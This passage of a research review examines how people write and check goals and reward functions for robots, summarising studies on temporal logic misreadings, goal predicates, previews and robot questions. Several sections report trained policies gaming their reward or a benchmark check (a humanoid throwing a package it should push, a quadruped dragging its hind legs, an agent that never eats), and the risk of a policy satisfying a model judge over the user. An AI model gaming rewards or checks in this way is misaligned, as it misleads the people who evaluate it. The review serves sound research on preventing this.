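The placeholder has a cause that better programming can't remove. An ordinary reward function, which Qian and colleagues call flat, depends on the current state and the current action. In Rescue World, neither records what the agent delivered last. They therefore split the reward into two functions that also take account of the agent's subtask, such as "go to a circle" or "deliver a square":

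- r_H(o⁻, s, o) scores the choice of subtask o in state s after the previous subtask o⁻.
- r_L(s, o, a) scores the action a in state s during subtask o.

With o⁻, "the same type as last time" takes a few lines of code. Qian and colleagues prove that the pair can express everything a flat function can, and more. The pair also helps where a flat function would be enough in principle. In a simulated kitchen, the instruction was to chop the tomato, then the onion, then the lettuce. A flat function can express this by checking each ingredient's coordinates, but only one of the flat programs was correct.

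They then asked people recruited through the site Prolific to judge the results. Thirty gave usable answers, half for Rescue World and half for the kitchen. Participants watched videos of trained agents without knowing which kind of reward each agent had been trained with, and rated how well the behaviour matched the written instruction, from 1 (least) to 5 (most).

| Instruction | Two-level rewards | Flat rewards |
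|---|---|---|
| Rescue World, finish one type first | 4.76 | 2.42 |
| Rescue World, overall | 4.64 | 3.46 |
| Kitchen, order of chopping | 4.47 | 1.70 |

Ratings for avoiding the danger zones were similar, which is unsurprising because the state already shows whether the agent is carrying something. Although average ratings were high, only 54% of the Rescue World policies with two-level rewards, and 12.5% of those with flat rewards, received a perfect overall score from every participant. Those percentages match 7 of 13 policies and 1 of 8, so the samples are small. The comparison also includes only policies that had completed their task.

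The study supports the claim that a more expressive reward function brings behaviour closer to a written instruction. It provides less evidence about goal checking, because the researchers wrote the instructions and the participants never saw a reward function. The participants recognised a failure by watching the agent, which is a different skill from finding the −1 in the code.

### Reaching the goal in the wrong way

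Even a reward function without such mistakes can produce behaviour nobody asked for. Lee and colleagues instructed a simulated humanoid robot to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact, and push it to a target. Policies they trained with Eureka's rewards threw the package to the target instead. This passed the benchmark's test, which, like a goal predicate, checks only where the package ends up.

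Their system, Reward Design Agent, adds a step in which a vision-language model compares videos of the trained policy with the instruction part by part. In one round, the humanoid leaned its torso against the box and pushed. The reward function contained a term for hand contact, but the reward for moving the box forward outweighed it. The system then multiplied the forward-motion reward by the weaker of the two hands' contact values, so that reward drops to zero if either hand leaves the box.

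Alignment scores measure how well a policy followed the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy was already reaching the target every time when its alignment score was only 0.30. Later revisions raised the score to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the benchmark's own reward function. Across all four humanoid tasks, Reward Design Agent scored 0.70 for alignment and Eureka 0.47, although Eureka completed the tasks slightly more often. The gap was much smaller on 12 simpler tabletop tasks, where Reward Design Agent scored 0.95 and Eureka 0.87. An arm that has to put a peg in a hole has fewer shortcuts available than a humanoid, which can obviously throw a package.

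GPT-4.1, a language model, produced these alignment scores, and a closely related model, GPT-5, guided the revisions. The two may share blind spots, in which case the system would learn to satisfy the judge as well as the user. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method and also had people compare the policies. A model that scored the videos gave the new policies 4.14 out of 5 and those from earlier methods 3.56. People preferred the new policies in 51% to 63% of direct comparisons, and the lower figure is close to chance. The paper's example of the problem is a four-legged robot that engineers reward for trotting forward, which can earn a high reward by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging the hind ones.

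Someone reading the trotting robot's reward function would see that it rewards forward speed and would probably approve, but the fault is obvious in the first seconds of a video. This suggests that checking the written goal alone is unreliable, at least for reward functions. Correcting a reward function is also slow. A planner can use a corrected formula at once, but a policy must be retrained, which took 10 million simulated steps for each candidate reward function in the humanoid tasks, and the new policy may find another shortcut.

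A longer instruction doesn't reliably help either. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) gave a language model an extremely detailed description of a known reward function and had it write a reward function from that description. They tested this on three simulated problems: pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and highway driving. They then ranked 500 trajectories by both functions and compared the rankings. The function written from the detailed description was often no closer to the original than one the model wrote with no description of the reward. None of the three problems involves a robot arm, but the result shows that errors can arise when words are turned into a reward, before training begins.

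### Commands without a separate goal

Vision-language-action models act without an explicit goal. RT-2, an early example, is a vision-language model that outputs robot actions as well as text. If a user tells a robot run by such a model to bring the coffee and keep away from the laptop, the network's parameters determine which object counts as the laptop and how far "away" is.

Quartey observes that the output of the learned model determines which decisions people can examine separately. SayCan, an earlier system, chooses from a list of skills, so a user can see, for example, that the robot is about to pick up a sponge. Code as Policies writes a program, and LIMP writes a formula. A model that outputs motor commands gives the user no skill, program or formula to examine, even if it interprets the instruction correctly.

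Some general-purpose robot models from 2025 produce readable text before they move. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 first generates a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates movements with that text as part of its input. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 writes its reasoning in ordinary language before it acts, and a companion model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, breaks long tasks into steps. In Figure's Helix, the larger network instead passes a list of numbers that people can't interpret to the smaller network that controls the movements.

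Readable text of this kind constrains the robot less than LIMP's formula does. LIMP's planner discards any route that violates the formula. A model such as π0.5 learns the link between text and movement, and training makes it likely, but not certain, that the arm does what the text describes. The network could generate "pick up the cup" and reach for the bowl. A user who sees one subtask at a time, while the robot is already working, also cannot check the whole goal.

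Another system in Quartey's dissertation, PACTS, tries to tighten this link. Its network generates a short movement and a forecast of which conditions will be true at each step, such as whether the gripper will be holding the cup. The network has to predict the two jointly because separate predictions could conflict. If the arm can pass the laptop on either side, for example, the network could choose to move left but forecast the result of moving right. Joint prediction makes such mismatches less likely, and a planner can use the forecasts to detect that a task has gone off course and choose another skill. Quartey stresses that this design does not prove that forecasts match outcomes, so he tests this by running the movements. People still have to supply the list of conditions and the model of what each skill does.

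The evidence for the two kinds of link also differs. Kim and colleagues distinguish between formal guarantees of robot safety, statistical evidence and plain test results, and find only limited evidence for methods that aim to make a learned policy itself safe. They also note that a valid plan can still lead to unsafe movements, so a planner's guarantee only partly holds when a learned policy carries out the steps.

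Developers could measure how strongly a text plan controls a robot's movement by keeping the camera images the same, changing one phrase in the plan from "left of the laptop" to "right of the laptop", and counting how often the movement changes to match. If the arm mostly goes left either way, a user's correction to the plan usually won't change what the robot does.

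## How well people write and read robot goals

A goal check works only if the person who reads the stated goal notices its errors and mostly leaves correct goals alone. Researchers who build robots around temporal logic often assume people can do this, because every symbol in a formula has a fixed meaning that anyone can look up. For *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched one research database for papers from 2012 to 2022 on interpretable, explainable or transparent uses of temporal logic. They found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. Three cited social-science research in support, but none had asked anyone except its own authors to interpret the specifications its method produced.

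A single search may miss some user studies, and Siu and colleagues discuss a few that it missed, but all the participants in those studies had some training in formal methods, the branch of computer science that specifies systems in mathematical logic and proves things about them. Few owners of household robots will have that training.

### Approving goals that allow failure

Siu and colleagues then tested 62 adults, whom they recruited from a pool of volunteers at MIT and from research groups in formal methods. The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team has to reach a flag and carry it home while avoiding red agents, which never move. For each question, participants saw the starting positions and a specification that blue's plans had to satisfy. The specifications were in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL whose conditions can include numerical limits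 and time windows. Participants had three possible answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins the game for blue.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and blue can still lose.

The last answer describes a misaligned goal. In the game, winning is the true objective and the specification is the stated goal. The participant has to work out whether the robot could meet one without the other, so the game is a fairly close model of a goal check in which the user sees only the written goal.

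Each participant judged 30 specifications, drawn at random from a pool of 60, and earned $5 plus 67 cents for every correct answer. The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. The five-point difference is small enough to be chance, but on average participants did no better than if they had approved every specification without reading it.

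Participants also tended to approve specifications they should have rejected. Their answers were right much more often than wrong when a specification was valid, but the reverse was true when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. They suggest that people may stop checking once they find one winning plan, which shows that a specification can work but not that it always will. A user could easily make the same mistake with the coffee task by reading "the cup is on the mat", picturing the arm going around the laptop, and approving a goal that also allows the arm to go over the laptop.

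Siu and colleagues tested whether the symbols were to blame by showing the specifications in three formats: the raw formula, an English version with one condition per line and indented blocks, and a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the English version, but the format made no significant difference to how often they were right. The length of the specification and how deeply its conditions were nested also made no significant difference, although there was a slight trend towards more errors on the complicated ones. All of the specifications were short compared with the rules that most mobile robots would need.

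People who knew more about formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was only 0.28, and scores varied a lot among the 13 who knew the subject well. These 13 were also very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Across all participants, confidence was slightly higher for correct answers, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Asking users how sure they are would therefore give very little information about which of their approvals a robot should trust.

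### Common misreadings

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the mistakes people make with LTL. The project began after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker, a roboticist, made a mistake in his short introduction to LTL, and neither he nor the audience, who knew some LTL, noticed.

After a first round with 90 students, which they used to find good questions, they ran three more with two groups of students from a university logic course and a group of researchers who had used or studied LTL. Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether a particular sequence of states satisfied a formula. Their error rates in the two translation tasks were:

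| Participants | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The researchers made errors about twice as often when writing formulas as when reading them. This gives some support to systems such as LIMP, in which a language model writes the formula and the user only reads an English version of it. Still, the researchers misread about one formula in seven, even though the formulas only described a panel of three coloured lights.

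The same few misunderstandings came up repeatedly. They are easier to follow in terms of the coffee task:

- A condition with no time operator applies only to the first step. If someone writes upright(cup) and means "always upright", the formula permits the robot to tip the cup from the second step onwards. Leaving out "always" was the most common mistake in writing.
- Many people thought that "p until q" allows p to continue forever without q ever happening. On that reading, an arm that holds the cup upright and never moves would satisfy the "until" formula for the coffee task. About half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud made this mistake.
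- Some people thought that p has to stop being true when q becomes true. The coffee formula requires the cup to be safe at the moment it reaches the mat, so these readers would conclude that no motion can satisfy it.
- People attached conditions to the wrong step, for example by writing "x and y" when they meant "x and then y".

One of the questions asked for a formula for "the red light is on in exactly one state, but not necessarily the first". It needs one more operator, X p, which means that p holds at the next step. A typical wrong answer was

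F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

This means that at some step the light is on, and from the next step it stays off forever. It is true of run A below, which is the run most people have in mind, but it is also true of run B, in which the light comes on twice.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | off | on | off | off |
| Run B | on | off | on | off |

In run B, the light is on at step 3 and off from then on, which is all the formula requires. It puts no limit on what happens before that step. A correct version is

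¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red)

Now the light has to be off at every step before the step when it is on, which rules out run B. The people who gave the wrong answer seem to have read "eventually" as "the first time". Fifteen students and two formal-methods researchers made this error, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. If the light were a dose of medicine, the wrong formula would let a robot give several doses before it stopped.

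This formula passes when a user tests it against the run they want. To catch the mistake, they have to think of an unwanted run that the formula still allows. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers about particular sequences of states and found, much as in their own study, that people had more trouble recognising a sequence that broke the formula than one that satisfied it.

Greenman and colleagues point out that their participants had no software for trying out the formulas and no real task to use them for. Software would help with some mistakes, but not if the user has the same wrong idea about both the formula and what the robot should do.

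### Too little and too much in a goal

Temporal logic is difficult, and a household robot might use something simpler. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) compared goal predicates with reward functions in a study of people who had no AI expertise. They first defined two ways a specification can differ from what is needed.

The target behaviour is a trace τ, a sequence of states and actions. A specification is underspecified if its best solutions include another trace as well as τ. It is overspecified if it picks out τ alone but a smaller specification would too. The size of a goal is the number of facts in it, and the size of a reward function is the number of nonzero entries. Each entry gives the score for taking a certain action while a certain fact is true.

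For example, suppose the user wants the cup on the mat with its handle to the right, and turning the handle either way takes the robot the same number of steps:

- {cup on mat} is underspecified, because the handle may end up on the left.
- {cup on mat, handle right} is neither underspecified nor overspecified.
- {cup on mat, handle right, gripper empty} is overspecified if putting down the cup always leaves the gripper empty.

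An underspecified goal is not necessarily misaligned, because the user may like the other behaviours it allows just as well.

In the main study, 15 people watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks, and a self-driving car picking up a passenger. After each video, they had to write a specification that would lead to the same behaviour. For a goal, they chose from a list of six or seven facts. For a reward function, they filled in a grid of scores, and the researchers' software computed what a robot with those scores would do. Participants got 18% of the goals right and 47% of the reward functions, although Rani and colleagues had expected goals to be easier.

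Three-quarters of the wrong goals contained facts that didn't belong, and very few left anything out. Participants were describing what happened in the video instead of how it ended. For example, they would include "the robot is holding the suitcase", which was true halfway through the video, along with facts about where the suitcase ended up. No final state can satisfy both, so the goal was impossible. Points for holding the suitcase do less damage in a reward function, because the robot can earn them on the way to the final state.

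Two follow-up studies suggest that the presentation of the task caused much of the difference:

| Version | Participants | Correct goals | Correct reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos also showed when a fact became false | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Suitcase task only, with scores for facts but not for actions | 15 | 67% | 67% |

The second row is based on only five people, but a rise from 18% to 73% is large for a small change to a video. The main study's comparison slightly favours reward functions, because it counts a reward function that allows behaviours besides the target as correct, but a goal with a missing fact as wrong. Without the underspecified reward functions, 38% were correct.

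Rani and colleagues also expected people to say too little more often than too much, but found the opposite. In both follow-up studies, every correct specification was overspecified. This is weak evidence that users rarely leave things out of a robot's goal, because the participants had just watched the behaviour they wanted and had a list of every fact in the robot's small world in front of them. They did not have to think of those facts themselves.

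In the reverse task, another 15 people read a correct goal or reward function and chose which of three videos showed the resulting behaviour. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for reward functions, about twice the score in the capture-the-flag study. The tasks were easier, and participants only had to compare a specification with three complete behaviours, one of which was always correct. In the capture-the-flag study, participants had to consider every plan the specification allowed, including plans they had not been shown. A user who has only the written goal has to do the same, which is one argument for adding a preview.

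Siu and colleagues describe an older study that shows a similar drop among students learning the specification language Z. The students were right 89% of the time about what symbols meant, 79% about logical implications, and 63% about operations that the specification defined incompletely.

Most participants in *Goals vs. Rewards* preferred goals, though they did no better with them. They took an average of 149 seconds to write a reward function and 82 to write a goal, and they rated writing the reward function as harder work. A designer could reasonably choose goals for that reason alone, since people may skip a check they find tiring. But users' preference for a format is poor evidence that they understand it, as the English version of the capture-the-flag specifications also showed.

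### Removing needless steps

Overspecification causes trouble when the world changes. Suppose a nurse tells a hospital robot to fetch some medication, go to room 1201, and hand the medication to the patient. On the way, the robot meets the patient in the corridor. If it follows the instructions literally, it goes to the empty room and then comes back. Li and Porfirio designed Distill to remove this kind of detail while keeping what the user cares about. It has five phases:

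1. The user describes the task in ordinary language.
2. The user builds a list of steps from a menu of actions, such as "move to the pharmacy" and "grab the ibuprofen".
3. The software removes any step that a later step implies. To deliver ibuprofen to the doctor, for instance, the robot must first pick it up and find the doctor, so it doesn't need separate instructions to do so. The user can put back a step that the software removed, or take out more.
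4. For each remaining step, the user indicates whether the robot has to perform that action or only bring about its result. "Deliver the ibuprofen" can become "the doctor has the ibuprofen", which would allow a nurse to bring it instead.
5. The user sorts the steps into groups, and the robot may do the steps within a group in any order.

Li and Porfirio recruited 61 people online. About half were given two outcomes to specify, and the rest made up their own task. Distill's software cut the lists of steps roughly in half, from an average of 9.5 to 4.5 for the set task and from 5.9 to 3.1 for people's own tasks. The researchers then moved objects around in the simulated hospital and had a planner plan the robot's actions. For the set task, the plans averaged 25 steps with the original instructions and 18 with the final version. This comparison includes only the 21 people whose instructions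 achieved both outcomes, so it measures efficiency, not whether Distill corrects wrong goals.

The software can work out which steps the robot needs to be given, but it has no information about why the user included each step. Among people with the set task, 18% put back at least one step that the software had removed, compared with 40% of those who made up their own task. Some may have misjudged what the robot could work out for itself, but others had their own reasons. One participant said the procedure mattered more to them than the end result. Another wanted the patient to get the medication before the robot delivered anything to the staff, although the set task didn't require that order.

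A step that looks redundant may also be the only sign of something the user wants. Suppose the only tea leaves in a kitchen are good ones on the top shelf, and the user writes "take the leaves from the top shelf, then make tea". A filter could drop the first instruction, since making tea implies getting leaves. If someone later puts poor leaves in a lower cupboard, the robot could use them under the shorter goal. Letting the user restore dropped steps reduces this risk, but only if they remember why they wrote the step.

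### Experts and reward functions

A goal written by a professional may still need a lot of correction from the user. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could for a task in a small grid world. The experts chose the reward function, the learning algorithm and its settings.

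The world has food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at any step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The aim is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward function for this world has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

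Even so, 53% of the experts wrote a reward function that failed to encode the task, meaning the best behaviour under it differed from the best behaviour for the task. In addition, 68% overfitted their reward function to the algorithm or settings they had chosen, so it could work well with those and badly with others.

Booth and colleagues trace some of the failures to how the experts thought about rewards. They tended to ask how good each situation was and give it a matching score. The algorithm, however, adds up the scores over time. An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose an expert gives 1 point when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.8 when it is only hungry, and 0 when it is both. That ranking makes sense. Now suppose that food and water are six steps apart. An agent that does the task properly eats for about ten steps, gets thirsty, walks six steps to the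 water, drinks, and walks six steps back:

(10 × 1 + 6 × 0 + 7 × 0.8) / 23 ≈ 0.68 points per step

An agent that stands at the water and drinks continually is thirsty at most about one step in ten, so it gets at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 points per step. It scores better even though it never eats. Each of the four numbers is reasonable, so nobody could see this problem by checking them one at a time.

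A user who reads a reward function line by line would make the same mistake as the experts. The user would also have less practice and, with only the text, could not train agents and revise the reward as the experts could. However, the 53% is the experts' error rate in writing rewards, and it does not show how many of those errors a second reader would have caught.

### Better notation

A natural reply is that these problems come from poor notation. Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, provide some evidence for this. They designed a version of LTL in which a long formula is split into levels. Take a task in which a robot has to move item a first and then items b and c in either order. If s means that the robot is at an item's starting place and t that it is at the item's destination, the ordinary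 formula is

F(s_a ∧ F(t_a ∧ F(s_b ∧ F t_b) ∧ F(s_c ∧ F t_c)))

The hierarchical version puts the order of the jobs in one line and the details of each job below it:

- Top level: F(A ∧ F B ∧ F C)
- Lower level: A = F(s_a ∧ F t_a), B = F(s_b ∧ F t_b), C = F(s_c ∧ F t_c)

Luo and Liu gave 25 people with STEM backgrounds a short introduction to LTL. The participants then read formulas for an arm that sorts blocks, and chose which of four English instructions each formula expressed. They were right 86.3% of the time with hierarchical formulas, taking 47 seconds on average, and 65.0% of the time with ordinary ones, taking 78 seconds. They preferred the hierarchical version in 73% of comparisons, except on a task that had few ordering rules.

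These percentages come from 20 people. Luo and Liu excluded another five whose responses had low accuracy, on the grounds that they did not understand temporal logic. This makes the notation look easier than it was for the whole group. If those five had guessed at random, the figures for all 25 would be about 74% and 57%, a slightly smaller advantage. The paired formulas were also not logically equivalent, so some of the difference may come from their meaning rather than their layout.

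The new notation can also mislead people. A reader might naturally replace A, B and C in the top line with their definitions. That gives an ordinary formula that no longer requires item a to come first, because "eventually A" is already true before the robot has moved anything, as long as it will do so later. The hierarchical language avoids this with a rule that A counts as true only when the job is finished, but users have to know that rule to read the goal correctly.

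Whether the notation would help with approval bias is less clear. Participants matched each formula to one of four descriptions, one of which was always right, so the study didn't test whether they could find a dangerous plan that a formula allowed. Siu and colleagues did test this, and laying out the same specifications as indented English or as a tree made no significant difference. Hierarchical formulas could still do better, since they change the formula itself and not only its layout, but someone would have to test them on goals that contain errors.

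### From games to kitchens

Siu and colleagues do not apply their 45% figure to real robots, and there are good reasons not to. Their participants were new to the game and to validating plans. Someone who checks goals for the same kitchen robot every day would get practice, and would see what happened after approving a bad goal. Household goals may also be much simpler than capture-the-flag specifications, and a goal like "keep the cup upright" is hard to misread.

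People might also be more careful at home, where a wrong approval could lose them a laptop, than in the study, where a wrong answer cost 67 cents. On the other hand, the participants had nothing else to do, whereas a user who wants coffee has a reason to press "approve" quickly. Half the specifications in the study were invalid. If nine out of ten household goals are valid, a user who approves everything will be right 90% of the time without catching any errors, and will have little reason to start checking.

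Familiar objects could make a robot's goal easier or harder to check. A user knows their own kitchen far better than a stranger knows a grid, and may quickly see that a goal makes no sense there. But Siu and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which computer scientists trained in Z reasoned less strictly when a specification referred to things in the real world, because they used what they knew about those things instead of relying on the specification. This habit is a problem when checking a robot's goal, since the user knows that nobody carries coffee over a laptop and may assume that the goal rules it out when it doesn't.

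Participants in the games also knew what winning meant, where every agent stood and what each could do. A household user may not know, for example, that the robot can't climb a ladder, so they may imagine the wrong plans even if they read the goal correctly.

For these reasons the exact percentages are unlikely to carry over, but the tendency to approve bad goals probably will. It appeared among trained students and newcomers, in two logics and two kinds of task, and rewriting the symbols in English did not remove it. The evidence that people can match a simple goal to a behaviour is fairly encouraging for short household tasks. A more direct test would show people goals for a robot in their own kitchen, make half of the goals allow a plan they would hate, and count how many of these bad goals they approve.

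## Previews of behaviour and questions from the robot

A user can understand every line of a goal and still fail to predict what the robot will do, because its behaviour also depends on what it can do and how it chooses between its options. A preview shows the user the result before the robot moves, and a question from the robot can direct them to the part of the goal that needs attention. Either could help users catch more errors, as the third premise requires.

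### Mistaken beliefs about the robot

In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) extended their earlier work on goal predicates to reward functions. Their simplest example has two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The user wants the safe state but has the switches mixed up, so they write a reward function that makes the robot press the wrong one. Rereading the function won't reveal the mistake, because every number in it is the one the user meant to write.

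The formal account compares two models of the same task:

- Dᴴ is what the user believes about the robot's actions and their effects, and Dᴿ is the robot's own model.
- An expectation is a limit on how often the robot visits certain states. "Never go above the laptop" sets that frequency to zero, and "reach the mat" requires it to be more than zero.
- The user accepts a reward function if every policy they think the robot might choose would meet all their expectations in Dᴴ.
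- An accepted reward function is misspecified if at least one policy that maximises it in Dᴿ breaks an expectation.

The user can therefore be wrong about what the actions do, which policy the robot will pick, or whether that policy meets their expectations.

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that in some cases no reward function can both satisfy the user and produce the behaviour they want. In the switch example, any reward function that gets the robot to the safe state looks wrong to the user, who thinks it leads to the unsafe one. This happens because the formal model attaches rewards to actions and the robot cannot act once it has reached an end state, so the user can only reward pressing a switch. If the user could reward reaching the safe state, a robot that knew the wiring would press the right switch. That is a reason to write goals in terms of outcomes, although the tea made from poor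 leaves shows that such goals can be incomplete too.

The robot can use the user's beliefs to work out what to ask. Suppose the user expects the arm to carry the coffee around the back of the laptop, but the arm is too short. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The robot finds the policies that would be optimal if the user's beliefs were true.
2. It marks every state that none of these policies visits as possibly forbidden. A state that one of them does visit can't be forbidden, because the user accepted the reward function with that policy in mind.
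3. It marks every state that all of them visit as possibly required.
4. It looks for a policy in its own model that visits all the possibly required states and avoids all the possibly forbidden ones. If it finds one, it acts without asking anything.
5. Otherwise, it asks about the states that stand in the way ("do I need to avoid this?" or "do I need to visit this?"), updates its lists and tries again.

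In the coffee task, the user never pictured the arm above the laptop, so the robot treats that space as possibly forbidden even if the reward function doesn't mention it. A user who would never have thought to write "don't go over the laptop" only has to say yes when the robot asks whether to avoid that space. The method can catch such omissions because it assumes that anything outside the plan the user imagined might matter.

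Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm with a simulated user in five kinds of grid world. It needed an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions, depending on the world, with the highest average in a grid of 121 squares. An older method that asks about possible side effects solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which asks no questions, broke an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations per problem. The new algorithm broke none, but the simulated user always answered correctly, and the algorithm had an exact copy of the user's beliefs, which a real robot would have to estimate. Its questions were also easy to put into words because each was about one square. In the coffee task, a state is a long list of numbers, so the robot would first have to group many states into something a person can recognise, such as "above the laptop".

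### Showing the plan

A robot can offer a preview without knowing what the user believes. *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, 2024) describes a preview built into Polaris, a tablet program for giving tasks to a mobile robot. The user draws a series of checkpoints and attaches goal predicates to each. The user can also add a condition to the line between two checkpoints, which the robot must wait for. A caregiver might write "resident alerted to lunchtime", followed by "tray at table" and "tray full", and have the robot wait in between until the resident responds.

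A standard planner works out the actions. The preview, called the Plan Visualizer, lists these actions in order over a map of the building, and the user can tap any action to see where everything would be after it.

Porfirio and colleagues tested Polaris with 32 people at the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory, of whom 17 had the preview and 15 did not. Participants had ten minutes to program a robot to help clear up after a dinner. The robot had to bring them a dirty cup and plate, wait while they washed the dishes and put them on a drying rack, and then move the dishes to a cupboard. If a participant forgot to include the wait, the robot would stop when the dishes weren't on the counter as expected.

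The researchers scored each program by how many of four objectives the robot met, how many it could have met, and how many actions a person would have to take for the run to end with all four met. Only the last differed significantly between the groups, in favour of the preview (p = 0.017). That was one of 12 comparisons, counting the questionnaires. If the preview had no effect and the measures were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one result this strong. Most of the other averages also favoured the preview, so it may well help, but how much is very uncertain.

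Eight of the 17 people with the preview wrote programs that were correct or nearly correct, compared with six of the 15 without it. Porfirio and colleagues also sorted the 17 by how they used the preview:

| Use of the preview | Participants | Average number of objectives the robot could meet, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked their work or fixed errors with it | 8 | 3.63 |
| Relied on it heavily but couldn't fix the errors | 2 | 0.50 |
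| Never opened it, or opened it without exploring the plan | 4 | 0.75 |
| Unclear | 3 | 0.66 |

The contrast doesn't show that the preview caused the good programs, because the researchers grouped people partly by the quality of their programs. Participants who knew more about robots also did better in general.

Four of the participants who failed had a preview available but hardly looked at it. Porfirio and colleagues recommend that software show feedback as soon as the user changes the program, which would deal with that problem. It would help less with the two who studied the plan and still couldn't repair their goals. Some participants said in interviews that goal predicates were hard to reason about, and a user who sees the wrong plan still has to work out which predicate to change.

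A user looking at a preview may also have to notice what they left out of the goal. Someone who forgot to include the wait would see the cup go from the counter to the cupboard, and would have to notice that nobody had washed it.

### Choosing between two paths

People who judge a single plan may approve it too easily, as they do with written goals. Showing them a second plan gives them something to compare it with. In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) used such comparisons to revise rules that were stricter than the users wanted. They had tested an earlier version of the method in 2018 with simulated users and one journey at a time, and in 2020 they tested it with people and many journeys.

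The robot carries materials around a simulated factory. Users draw traffic rules on a map, including one-way and two-way roads, areas to avoid and speed-limit zones. At first the robot obeys every rule. The software then shows the user two paths for the same journey, with the time each takes and the rules each breaks, and asks which they prefer.

Each rule has a hidden penalty in seconds, and the software assumes that users prefer the path with the lower total of travel time and penalties. Suppose the path that obeys every rule takes 90 seconds and a shortcut through an area the robot should avoid takes 60. If the user picks the shortcut, the penalty for entering that area must be at most 30 seconds. If they later reject a shortcut through the same area that would save 10 seconds, the penalty must be at least 10. Each answer narrows the range, and the software chooses the next journey by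 looking for an alternative that would save a lot of time.

The 31 participants drew an average of 21 rules and then made up to 20 choices. All but one accepted at least one path that departed from their original rules, and they chose the alternative 44% of the time. Before the choices, journeys took an average of 1.81 times as long as they would have with no rules. Afterwards they took 1.55 times as long, about 14% less. The reduction was largest for people with the most restrictive rules.

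Wilde and colleagues conclude that users hadn't realised how much their rules would slow the robot down. The participants' choices support this, since they could see exactly which rules they were giving up. Ten participants had used the system before, and their initial rules varied less in how much they slowed the robot, which also suggests that people learn about these delays through experience. The shorter journeys are weaker evidence that the final goals were better, because relaxing any rule tends to save time, and the simulated factory had no people whom a speeding robot could hit. Participants' average rating of how well they had specified the robot's behaviour was between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10 at every stage, so they didn't feel that the revision had made much difference.

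This kind of comparison is useful for goals that are too strict. The software starts with every rule at its strictest and only relaxes them, so it can't find a rule that the user forgot to draw. Almost half the participants wanted to edit their rules while making the choices, which the study didn't allow. Some disliked having to pick "the lesser of two evils". Others rejected a path because it broke both an important rule and a minor one, although they would have happily given up the minor one. The software could not identify which rule caused the rejection.

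### Naming the uncertain feature

A robot can avoid that ambiguity by saying which feature it is unsure about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) introduces Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, a method for choosing that feature. It starts from demonstrations in which the user guides the arm through the coffee task by hand. In some, the cup passes close to the laptop, and in others it stays well away. The user may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright.

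The mathematics shows why the robot can't tell. The method assumes that the probability of a person demonstrating a trajectory τ is proportional to

exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + …)

Here φ is a feature's total over the trajectory, θ is how much the user cares about that feature, and β is how consistently the demonstrations reflect it. Only the product of β and θ affects behaviour. The demonstrations therefore look the same whether the user was distracted (β is zero) or didn't care about the feature (θ is zero), and more demonstrations of the same kind won't distinguish the two cases.

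The robot chooses its question in six steps:

1. It calculates how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. People who are paying attention to a feature tend to keep it fairly constant.
2. It compares each variance with two reference distributions, since a large variance for one feature may be normal for another. These come from simulated demonstrators, some of whom pursue the feature and some of whom ignore it.
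3. A language model removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task. In the coffee scene, these should be the distances to the apple, bowl, fork and marker.
4. The robot calculates the probability of every possible set of neglected features and picks the most likely set.
5. It names those features, for example by saying that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.
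6. It learns a reward function from all the demonstrations. For the laptop, it relies mainly on the new ones, and for the other features mainly on the old ones.

An example with invented numbers shows how the fourth step works. Suppose there are two features, and the observed variance in laptop distance is eight times as likely if the user neglected the laptop. The variance in height above the table is five times as likely if the user paid attention to height. The robot multiplies the two figures for each possibility:

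| Neglected features | Relative likelihood | Probability, if all four were equally likely beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 5 = 5 | 9% |
| Laptop only | 8 × 5 = 40 | 74% |
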